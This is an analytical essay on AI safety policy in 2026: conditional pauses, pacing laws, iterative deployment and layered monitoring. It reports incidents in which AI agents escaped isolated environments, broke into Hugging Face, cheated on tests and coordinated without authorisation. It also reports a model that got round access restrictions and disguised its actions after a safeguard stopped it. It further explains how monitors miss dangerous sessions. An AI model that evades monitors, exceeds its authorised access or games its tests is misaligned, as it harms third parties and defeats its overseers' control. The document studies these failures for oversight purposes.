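The result deserves some caution. Even if the ten were a random sample of similar failures, a system that could mitigate only three in four would have about a 6% chance of mitigating all ten. Known failures are also easier to work on than unnoticed ones, and a mitigated failure may still occur. People would need to check that each fix works outside the tests that the automated researchers could see, because AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes in how researchers score them. Judging by METR's attempt to have models design evaluations, they are also probably worse at choosing what to test than at improving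 a score. If people have to check the results, their time will limit how much automation can speed up the science.

The study also doesn't show that safety research needs models stronger than today's. The automated researchers ran on models that existed by August 2026, and the treaty's drafters and supporters of the hardwired pause would let people keep using current models. At most, the study is a reason to write a ban that leaves existing models available for safety work. But safety researchers often fine-tune a model to draw out a hidden ability, plant a fault for others to find, or repair a fault. The Sanders and Casar pause would stop them from doing this with any model above its threshold, unless the bill makes an exception.

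Researchers would still have years of work to do with existing models, such as explaining how models behave, repairing faulty tests and finding reliable ways to test safeguards. They could also use these models to work faster. On Greenblatt's optimistic figures, and if the gain stayed constant, five years with systems that triple the pace of research would add about as much progress as one year with much stronger systems, without anyone having to trust the stronger systems first.

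Prediction is harder to improve under a ban. To validate a model of how capabilities grow, forecasters have to compare its predictions with new systems, and a ban on frontier training would leave them with no new frontier systems. They could test its predictions on small models below the limit, but would still not know whether the pattern continued above it. Similarly, researchers might show convincingly that a method for detecting scheming works on every model they have, and still disagree about whether it would work on a much more capable one.

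A government could let researchers train a slightly stronger model at a closely guarded site, perhaps one of the special research centres that Eichengreen and colleagues propose, and see whether the methods still worked. That would give better evidence than any amount of work on old models. But it would exempt the activity the ban is supposed to stop, and someone would have to judge, before the science was mature, that the next step was small enough for a mistake to be survivable.

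## Conditional pauses and a slower pace

Many people who reject a ban still want developers to hold back when safety work falls behind. Some favour a conditional pause, in which a developer stops only while it lacks the safeguards required by its own rules or by law. Others would slow development without stopping it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presents the argument for both, which is that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, even if AI systems do most of the safety work.

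### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls the rule behind a conditional pause an if-then commitment. He gives its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place.

His worked example concerns AI that could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons:

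1. The developer chooses a tripwire. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. The developer may deploy a model with this ability only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice. Training the model to refuse was not enough in 2024, because users could word their requests in ways that got round the refusals.
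3. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training.
4. A developer that can't meet these conditions may not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before any model reaches the tripwire.

An if-then commitment places little burden on developers while models are weak, so people can support it whether they think dangerous AI is two years away or twenty. In the earlier decision model, the developer would bear the losses from waiting only once the chance of disaster had become substantial. But for the commitment to work, someone has to detect the dangerous capability, know how to build the safeguards, and bear the losses from stopping. Anthropic had trouble with all three.

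### Anthropic's pledge

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made an if-then commitment to pause training if a model reached a new safety level before that level's safeguards were ready. The policy's third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

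Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed, and its own uncertainty made a weak case to anyone else.
- The political climate had turned against regulation. Governments were putting competitiveness and economic growth first, and discussion of safety had made little headway at the US federal level.
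- No company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The ambiguity explains why the pledge didn't persuade others, but it is a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop the pledge, because the company already had a rule to apply the stricter safeguards in unclear cases. The third reason for dropping it is stronger. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and trained a model that needed protection no company can provide, it would have had to stop, perhaps for years, until a government helped, while its rivals carried on. Greenblatt's argument that a relatively responsible company shouldn't always wait alone applies directly here.

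Karnofsky's primer also outlines a defence. He presents voluntary commitments partly as prototypes that companies can test before regulators adopt anything similar. Anthropic's prototype produced some useful results. The company built better filters against weapons advice to comply with it, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. If another part of a prototype doesn't work, the company should change it.

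Critics can answer that Karnofsky's definition includes the delay, so a commitment without it is only a plan. Anthropic also made the change before it reached the levels at which the pledge would have been most burdensome. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the independent blog Tech Trenches, makes a similar complaint about the company's later promises to slow down, which last until Anthropic is satisfied, "and Anthropic decides what satisfied means."

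Outsiders can rely on a company's pledge to pause only if they believe the company will keep it even when that is expensive. The change in February gave them less reason to believe this of any company, including those that haven't changed their policies. Karnofsky notes that regulators could enforce if-then commitments instead, which would address the problem of the company changing its mind but not the problem of an ambiguous threshold.

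### Company pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work later that year:

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident of its additional safeguards |
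| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the August pauses, which followed an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents. Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed it to an agent that got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer when agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall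 Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has fully resumed. On 30 November, the company referred to the September pause in the past tense, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), but reports of that statement give no restart date.

Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* translates a passage in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it as a proactive step towards a higher standard of security. The company wanted to improve the new model's alignment and better protect its weights. It has continued small-scale research during the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait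 longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check its training delay, because only the company knew the original date and will know when training starts. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay on 30 November. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes the company did postpone something.

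Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. It is holding back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but this delay will affect what it can sell in 2027 more than what it sells now. Most of the cost to the company is therefore still to come, though that doesn't make it insincere.

### Amodei's proposals

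Amodei had only recently come to support slowing AI development. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei thought a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

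Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently, so researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from them. Current models can do both, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

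Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the first step and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But the first step only lets outsiders check what a company does. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that actually slowing down depended on others, and that the second step would need the US government to exempt competitors from antitrust law before they could agree on a pace.

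The delay and the 14-day wait came with a second essay on 30 November. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a law with five elements. Three cover risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators. The other two would directly slow development:

- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
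- An agency could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he gives no values for the thresholds.

The power to block models would turn Karnofsky's if-then commitment into law, with an agency choosing the tripwire. The agency would have the same difficulty with ambiguous tests that Anthropic had. The waiting period largely avoids this problem because it runs for a fixed time. It also puts the burden of proof on the agency, since the developer may go ahead after 90 days unless officials find a reason to extend the wait.

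### How much a waiting period would slow development

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

Suppose the old model lets researchers work at 1.5 times their unaided speed and the new one at 2 times. The rule restricts only the new model, so during a 90-day wait they use the old one and do 135 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing 45 days' worth in 22.5 days. The 90-day wait has therefore delayed the next model by only about three weeks. In general:

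delay = wait × (1 − old speed/new speed)

If the new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, the same wait would cause a delay of 81 days. The rule would therefore work as a speed limit should, with little effect on ordinary progress and a large effect when AI suddenly got much better at building AI.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits give these totals:

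| Length of each wait | Most it could delay the sixth generation | Delay if each generation doubles the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | 12 months | 6 months |
| 90 days | 18 months | 9 months |

Even the longest statutory wait would probably fall short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, unless each generation brought an enormous jump or an agency extended the waits. The calculation leaves out training time, and computing power may limit progress more than research speed does. If so, researchers would have spare time in which the wait didn't slow them, and the delay would be even shorter.

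Developers could also weaken the rule without breaking it. The proposed wait covers only a *much* more capable model, so a company might release one large advance as several small ones. The exemption for safety work is another problem, because a method for finding out why a model cheats at a task may also make the model better at the task. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the company decides which kind of research it is doing.

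### OpenAI's proposed limit on capability

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if nobody could understand it. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

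This is also an if-then commitment, but OpenAI would define the "if" partly by perplexity. A model's perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text that actually comes next. If that average is 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. A developer can measure it early in a model's development, without deciding which dangerous tasks to test.

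Perplexity is harder to compare between companies because their models can divide text differently. Suppose one model reads a word as two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/10, while another reads it as a single piece and gives it 1/100. Their predictions are equally good, because 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, but the first model's perplexity on that word is 10 and the second's is 100. Companies could correct for this by agreeing on a common unit and text. But perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its model became much more capable.

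Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists the questions Altman and Brockman leave unanswered: where the first limit lies, who would verify that companies respect it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. They rely on agreement among developers, whereas Amodei wants a law. If Congress passes one, it is more likely than an agreement to bind a company that doesn't want to slow down.

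### What developers can learn in the time

The proposed periods are short compared with the time most safety research takes. The next table compares them with the duration of earlier work and shows how much a rival's time horizons would grow meanwhile if they doubled every four months.

| Period | Growth in a rival's time horizons | Safety work of about that length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | One full METR evaluation, which takes at least one to two weeks |
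| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | METR's brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published about six weeks afterwards |
| 60 days | 1.4 times | The eight weeks of laboratory work in the biology trial, without recruitment or analysis |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | The same laboratory work, plus a month to recruit people and analyse the results |
| 1 year | 8 times | The lower end of what Amodei hopes to gain |

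Six weeks is enough for work that a company already knows how to do. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains its most sensitive models on computers that few people can access, and it is checking its training tasks and data for faults that could teach a model to misbehave. One could reasonably expect results from all of this by January.

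The same period is much too short for questions that nobody knows how to answer, such as how to prove that a model isn't scheming. Even a study that uses a well-understood method may take longer. The biology trial's results appeared about half a year after the laboratory work, when newer models were already in use. A 90-day wait would come closer to covering such a study if evaluators had volunteers trained and tasks agreed by the first day. Otherwise, they would spend much of the wait setting up.

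A delay also helps only if what evaluators find can change a decision. If an evaluator found something alarming on day 80 of a 90-day wait, an agency could extend the wait under Amodei's proposal, but under Anthropic's 14-day rule the company alone would decide. None of the company pauses so far has had a published release criterion that an outsider could have used to object to a restart.

### Too little, or too much

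Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided 85 was fairer than 50. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even the statutory wait is too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he says nothing in the proposal would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today."

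The calculation above supports Yoon for moderate accelerations, which the wait would barely affect. But many supporters of pacing want only to prevent an extreme acceleration. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. People who think today's speed is already dangerous will find that goal inadequate, however well the rule works.

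Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is a conditional pause, but he doesn't say what evidence would trigger it. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or why he expects to notice in time if it isn't. Amodei could partly answer this by publishing a list of findings that would change his mind.

The opposite objection is that even a short delay lets a competitor take the lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led by three months, two such delays would use up the lead. Meanwhile, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on a partisan website, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.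 OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

A law would remove most of this problem within the United States, since every frontier company would have to wait, but it would not bind Chinese developers. If six 90-day waits delayed American companies by nine months, they could lose most or all of a six-to-twelve-month lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, as ChinaTalk suggests. Amodei would combine the law with tighter controls on chip exports. The case for pacing is therefore strongest when waits are short enough to fit within the lead, but short waits also allow the least safety research.

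Some people in the industry suspect that the rules would protect the companies proposing them. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argues that a law aimed only at frontier companies, which can afford many lawyers, would let them write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about restraining the officials who could shut it down.

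Amodei's law would not apply to smaller companies until they approached the frontier, though the cost of audits and risk assessments might then deter some of them. The waiting period for much more capable models might even help challengers, because companies behind the frontier would have no such model to delay and could use the time to catch up.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. As a test, he suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

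## Iterative deployment and monitoring

A pause helps only if developers learn something while it lasts. Supporters of iterative deployment think developers learn most by releasing a system in stages and watching people use it. If they are right, weak evidence is a reason to deploy carefully, because a long wait without use would barely improve the evidence.

### The deployment cycle

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes one turn of the cycle. OpenAI had built a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods, and that had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company went through these steps:

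| Step | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Limited release | Gave the model to some of its own staff, under monitoring |
| Observation | Noticed behaviour that its existing tests had missed |
| Response to the fault | Paused access |
| New test | Turned the incidents into adversarial tests |
| Better safeguard | Trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it |
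| Renewed release | Restored limited access, with monitoring |

The faults came largely from the model's persistence. In one case it had instructions to share its results only inside OpenAI, but the public benchmark it was working on called for open submissions. Earlier models gave up when they met the restrictions on outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a way around them and posted its results publicly. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private answers, and when a safeguard stopped it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. OpenAI's older controls judged each action separately, so they could allow a series of actions that would have been unacceptable as a whole.

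To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company rated everything they missed as low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried to access other employees' machines without good reason. OpenAI also warns that a replayed model doesn't always misbehave again in the same way, so a replay without misbehavior is weaker evidence than a week of real use without it.

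Stopping a model doesn't always undo what it has done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public submission, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, and another company's model built on it. The leak did no harm, since it concerned a faster way to train a small language model, but OpenAI could not have recalled something dangerous either. thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a developer can responsibly go much faster with a closed deployment than with an open one, because it has better options when something goes wrong. A developer that publishes a model's weights has almost none of these options.

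### The continuity assumption

Iterative deployment works only if the current system resembles the next one closely enough for developers to learn from it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states this assumption. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive suddenly. In that case, developers can only practise for its arrival, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

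Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states a more exact version of this assumption. It calls it approximate continuity, meaning that general capability won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The assumption doesn't limit how fast capability grows over time, so if AI sped up research greatly, progress could satisfy it and still be too fast for the cycle. Suppose one cycle takes two months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.4 during that cycle. If progress becomes ten times as fast, they grow by a factor of 32, and the system is long out of date by the time the developer finishes learning about it.

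Critics have complained that OpenAI's version of iterative deployment leaves open how much time will pass between one system and the next. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data. If that trend is steep, continuous progress can still leave little time between systems.

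A safeguard can also fail suddenly while capability grows gradually. Suppose an isolated test environment has a weakness that takes an hour of persistent work to find. A model that gives up after 50 minutes never gets out, and one that carries on for 70 minutes nearly always does. A 40% increase in persistence has raised the escape rate from zero to almost 100%. Someone who monitored only the first model would have seen no escapes. OpenAI's long-running model was a mild case of this, since it got past restrictions that had stopped its predecessors.

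thezvi supports iterative deployment for present systems but expects more breaks of this kind. He thinks safety methods may stop working just as capabilities make failures more dangerous, because the new capabilities are what defeat the methods. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also become less reassuring about the pace. In September 2026 he wrote on OpenAI's website that systems in the next few years would probably bring capability jumps at least as large as recent ones, and would increasingly drive their own development. A large advance over several years can still consist of small steps. But developers would need to complete more turns of the cycle in the same time, and to have people free to act on what each turn revealed.

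The assumption also affects who bears the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the 2025 post tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI does say in the post that it may restrict a risky model to trusted users, or keep the model private and release tools the model has developed. But it doesn't say what evidence would lead it to do so, and people who want a halt would have to find that evidence in a system the company controls.

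### Resilience and slow diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly for learning by use. They want governments to put resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, ahead of prevention, for instance through better computer security and incident reporting. Since nobody knows which dangers are real, they prefer measures that help in many possible futures. They also worry that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

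Their argument depends on AI spreading slowly. A new method has to become a product, and then organisations have to change how they work, which has taken decades with technologies such as electricity. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, rules and caution slow adoption further. People would therefore have time to notice faults while few important activities depended on the system.

Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect gradual changes in medicine or employment, but it gives much less protection from a system that can cause harm before it is widely adopted. A criminal can use a model for hacking without any institution's approval, and a developer can run a model thousands of times before it has any customers. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only.

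Hugging Face's response to the break-in is an example of resilience. According to KQED, the company noticed the attack and stopped it without help, while OpenAI did not trace it to its own tests until days later. Hugging Face's defences limited the damage after OpenAI's safeguards had failed. Most organisations are probably less well prepared than a company that specialises in AI, and defences of this kind would not help much once someone had released a dangerous pathogen.

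### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The agents were supposed to work on practice problems in isolated environments, mostly without contact with each other. Metz and Stone explain in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see how far the models could go. This is good practice for reducing the elicitation gap, but it made the test dangerous.

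The trouble began weeks earlier, during training. Most dates in the next table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the account of the June alert comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed, but the people who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance |
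| 27 June | Communicated without permission and moved around the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | Caused an outage on an internal system | Security staff closed some routes and rebuilt the system, and the evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Regained contact with each other and with the internet | OpenAI records no response |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
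| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | An alert on 19 July started the investigation that traced the attack |

The agents got into 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, doing much of this within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The company says the events did not affect its customers' data.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while looking for a way to pass their test. Many of them were stuck. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed. Most agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

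OpenAI identifies four contributing faults: exploiting loopholes for reward, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and taking on other agents' goals. Some agents recognised that an action was probably unauthorised but took it anyway. In one case, an agent waited until another told it to proceed and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during these evaluations. The company explained on 18 August that it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it then considered the riskiest work. It had therefore built better monitoring for staff use of the long-running model, but this didn't cover the tests in which another model's agents were meanwhile getting round their restrictions.

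OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. In the account, the company said it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. That may have been accurate for that model, but it did not cover the company's other models. The newsletter attacksurfaceai cites the two cases together as a reason to regulate models that companies use only internally.

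### Monitoring and the replay

On 29 October OpenAI described how it had expanded its monitoring. The system works in layers, because dangerous sessions are rare and a detailed review of every session would take too much computing power. Diario TI sets out the stages:

1. Light classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.
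2. A second AI model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent can read the whole history and run code to reconstruct what happened.
4. In sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

A hypothetical example shows why this helps. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are dangerous. The classifiers flag 90 of them, along with 1% of the harmless sessions, or about 10,000. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, which is far too low a rate to have people check every flag. If the reviewer forwards 90% of the dangerous sessions and 1% of the false alarms, 81 dangerous sessions and about 100 harmless ones remain. A third layer with the same accuracy leaves 73 dangerous sessions and one harmless one. People can now trust the alerts, but the three layers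 have missed 27 of the 100 dangerous sessions.

OpenAI then replayed the July attack with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the point in the attack when the agents had breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as saying this "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity".

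The replay is encouraging, but it was a favourable test for the monitors. OpenAI ran it itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent check has appeared. The company had also used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor is likely to recognise an incident that helped its designers improve it, but the next incident may look different.

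The replay also can't show what people would have done with the warning. The real alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the first sighting came more than six weeks before it. Both gave OpenAI much more than 30 hours' notice, but the tests continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report as showing that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Faster detection would solve only the problem of missed signs.

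A real case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, eight days had passed between the breach at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The isolation failed again in September, but this time people acted, and OpenAI paused this kind of training for 11 days.

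One success is still a small sample. If the monitors caught only 5% of such escapes, they would have a 5% chance of catching the single one that OpenAI describes. The company can't easily count the escapes the monitors miss, but it sensibly looks for some of them by sending the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers didn't flag.

An alert after the event also does little good if the first dangerous action is irreversible. OpenAI has planned to move towards checking high-risk actions before a model carries them out, according to Blockchain News. This would prevent some harm, but the check has to be fast, and every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

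### What clean operation can prove

When a deployed system runs without failures, its developer can estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose each session fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* sessions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* equals ln 20, or about 3. After *n* sessions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

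The next table shows how many clean sessions a developer needs to support different claims, and how long collecting them would take at 10,000 sessions a day.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean sessions needed | Time at 10,000 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 months |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 820 years |

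A popular chatbot can collect three million sessions quickly, while a model that only staff may use will take far longer. Limiting a release therefore reduces both the possible harm and the evidence about how often the system fails. If a developer sees no failures in 3,000 sessions with trusted users and then opens the system to a million sessions a day, as many as 1,000 failures a day would be consistent with its earlier record.

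The bound also assumes that the developer would notice a failure. If monitors catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. For failures that OpenAI's first layer misses, only the random 5% sample gives any evidence. Even if the later layers recognised every failure in that sample, a million sessions would yield about 50,000 useful trials, so the bound on these failures would be 3/50,000, or 60 in a million.

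The runs in the July tests were not independent of one another. More than a thousand agents took part, but once one of them found a way out, it told others. A hundred clean runs before that discovery would have been poor evidence about the hundred runs after it. Human attackers share methods too, so a safeguard may hold through millions of conversations and then fail for thousands of people in the week after someone publishes a way round it.

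Estimating a failure rate from clean sessions also requires conditions to stay the same, but the deployment cycle is designed to change them. When a developer retrains a model to fix a fault, it hopes the new model is safer, but the earlier clean sessions came from the old one. The developer must either restart the count or argue that the old sessions still apply, which requires an understanding of the model that nobody yet has. A company that ran 10,000 sessions a day and replaced its model every two months would collect about 600,000 sessions per model. Even if none of them failed, the company could not show a failure rate below about 1 in 200,000 from those sessions alone.

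New uses have the same effect even if the model stays the same. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were more than 40 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved problem as a given problem that some model had solved. A long clean record on solvable problems would have given little warning of what they did when stuck. People tend to give a stronger model harder tasks, so they may start using it in the conditions where it has the least track record.

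A clean deployment record, however long, cannot support a claim that a system will not cause a catastrophe such as extinction. After *n* sessions without a failure, a failure rate of 3/*n* is still possible, which would mean about three failures in the next *n* sessions. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure in the coming year is below about 1%, a developer would need 300 clean years of similar use. This uncertainty is tolerable for failures that people can correct afterwards, such as a rude answer or even a stolen database.

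Supporters can reply that developers should count the small failures that come before a large one, but developers would also need to know how often small failures lead to large ones. Suppose fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions lead to an escape and fewer than 1 in 1,000 escapes lead to a catastrophe, so that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 100 million per session. A developer could establish the first figure with 300,000 sessions without an escape, but establishing the second from experience would take 3,000 escapes without a catastrophe. It would instead have to rely on an inability argument about what escaped models can do, or on safeguards outside the test environment. A scheming model might also produce no small failures until it expected a large one to succeed.

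### Whether the two cases support the position

OpenAI says its experience with the long-running model reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The case supports the central claim that use exposes faults that tests miss. Staff saw the model do things that no existing test had covered, and the company turned those observations into new tests. Improving performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. A developer that had kept the model unused while refining its old tests would probably have found these faults much later.

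The Hugging Face attack was more informative, but it harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. If so, it is valuable to discover the problem while the agents are still clumsy enough to obstruct each other's work. In September OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, so other developers can learn to avoid the same faults.

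Critics can point out that the attack arose from internal testing, before the cycle had properly begun, and that staged release assumes this stage is safe. Some readers of OpenAI's framework thought the model had already met the "Critical" threshold for hacking. When Fortune (2026) asked about this, the company did not answer directly. It later named a different model, Astra, as the first to cross that threshold. If those readers were right, OpenAI was running a model in its highest risk category without recognising it.

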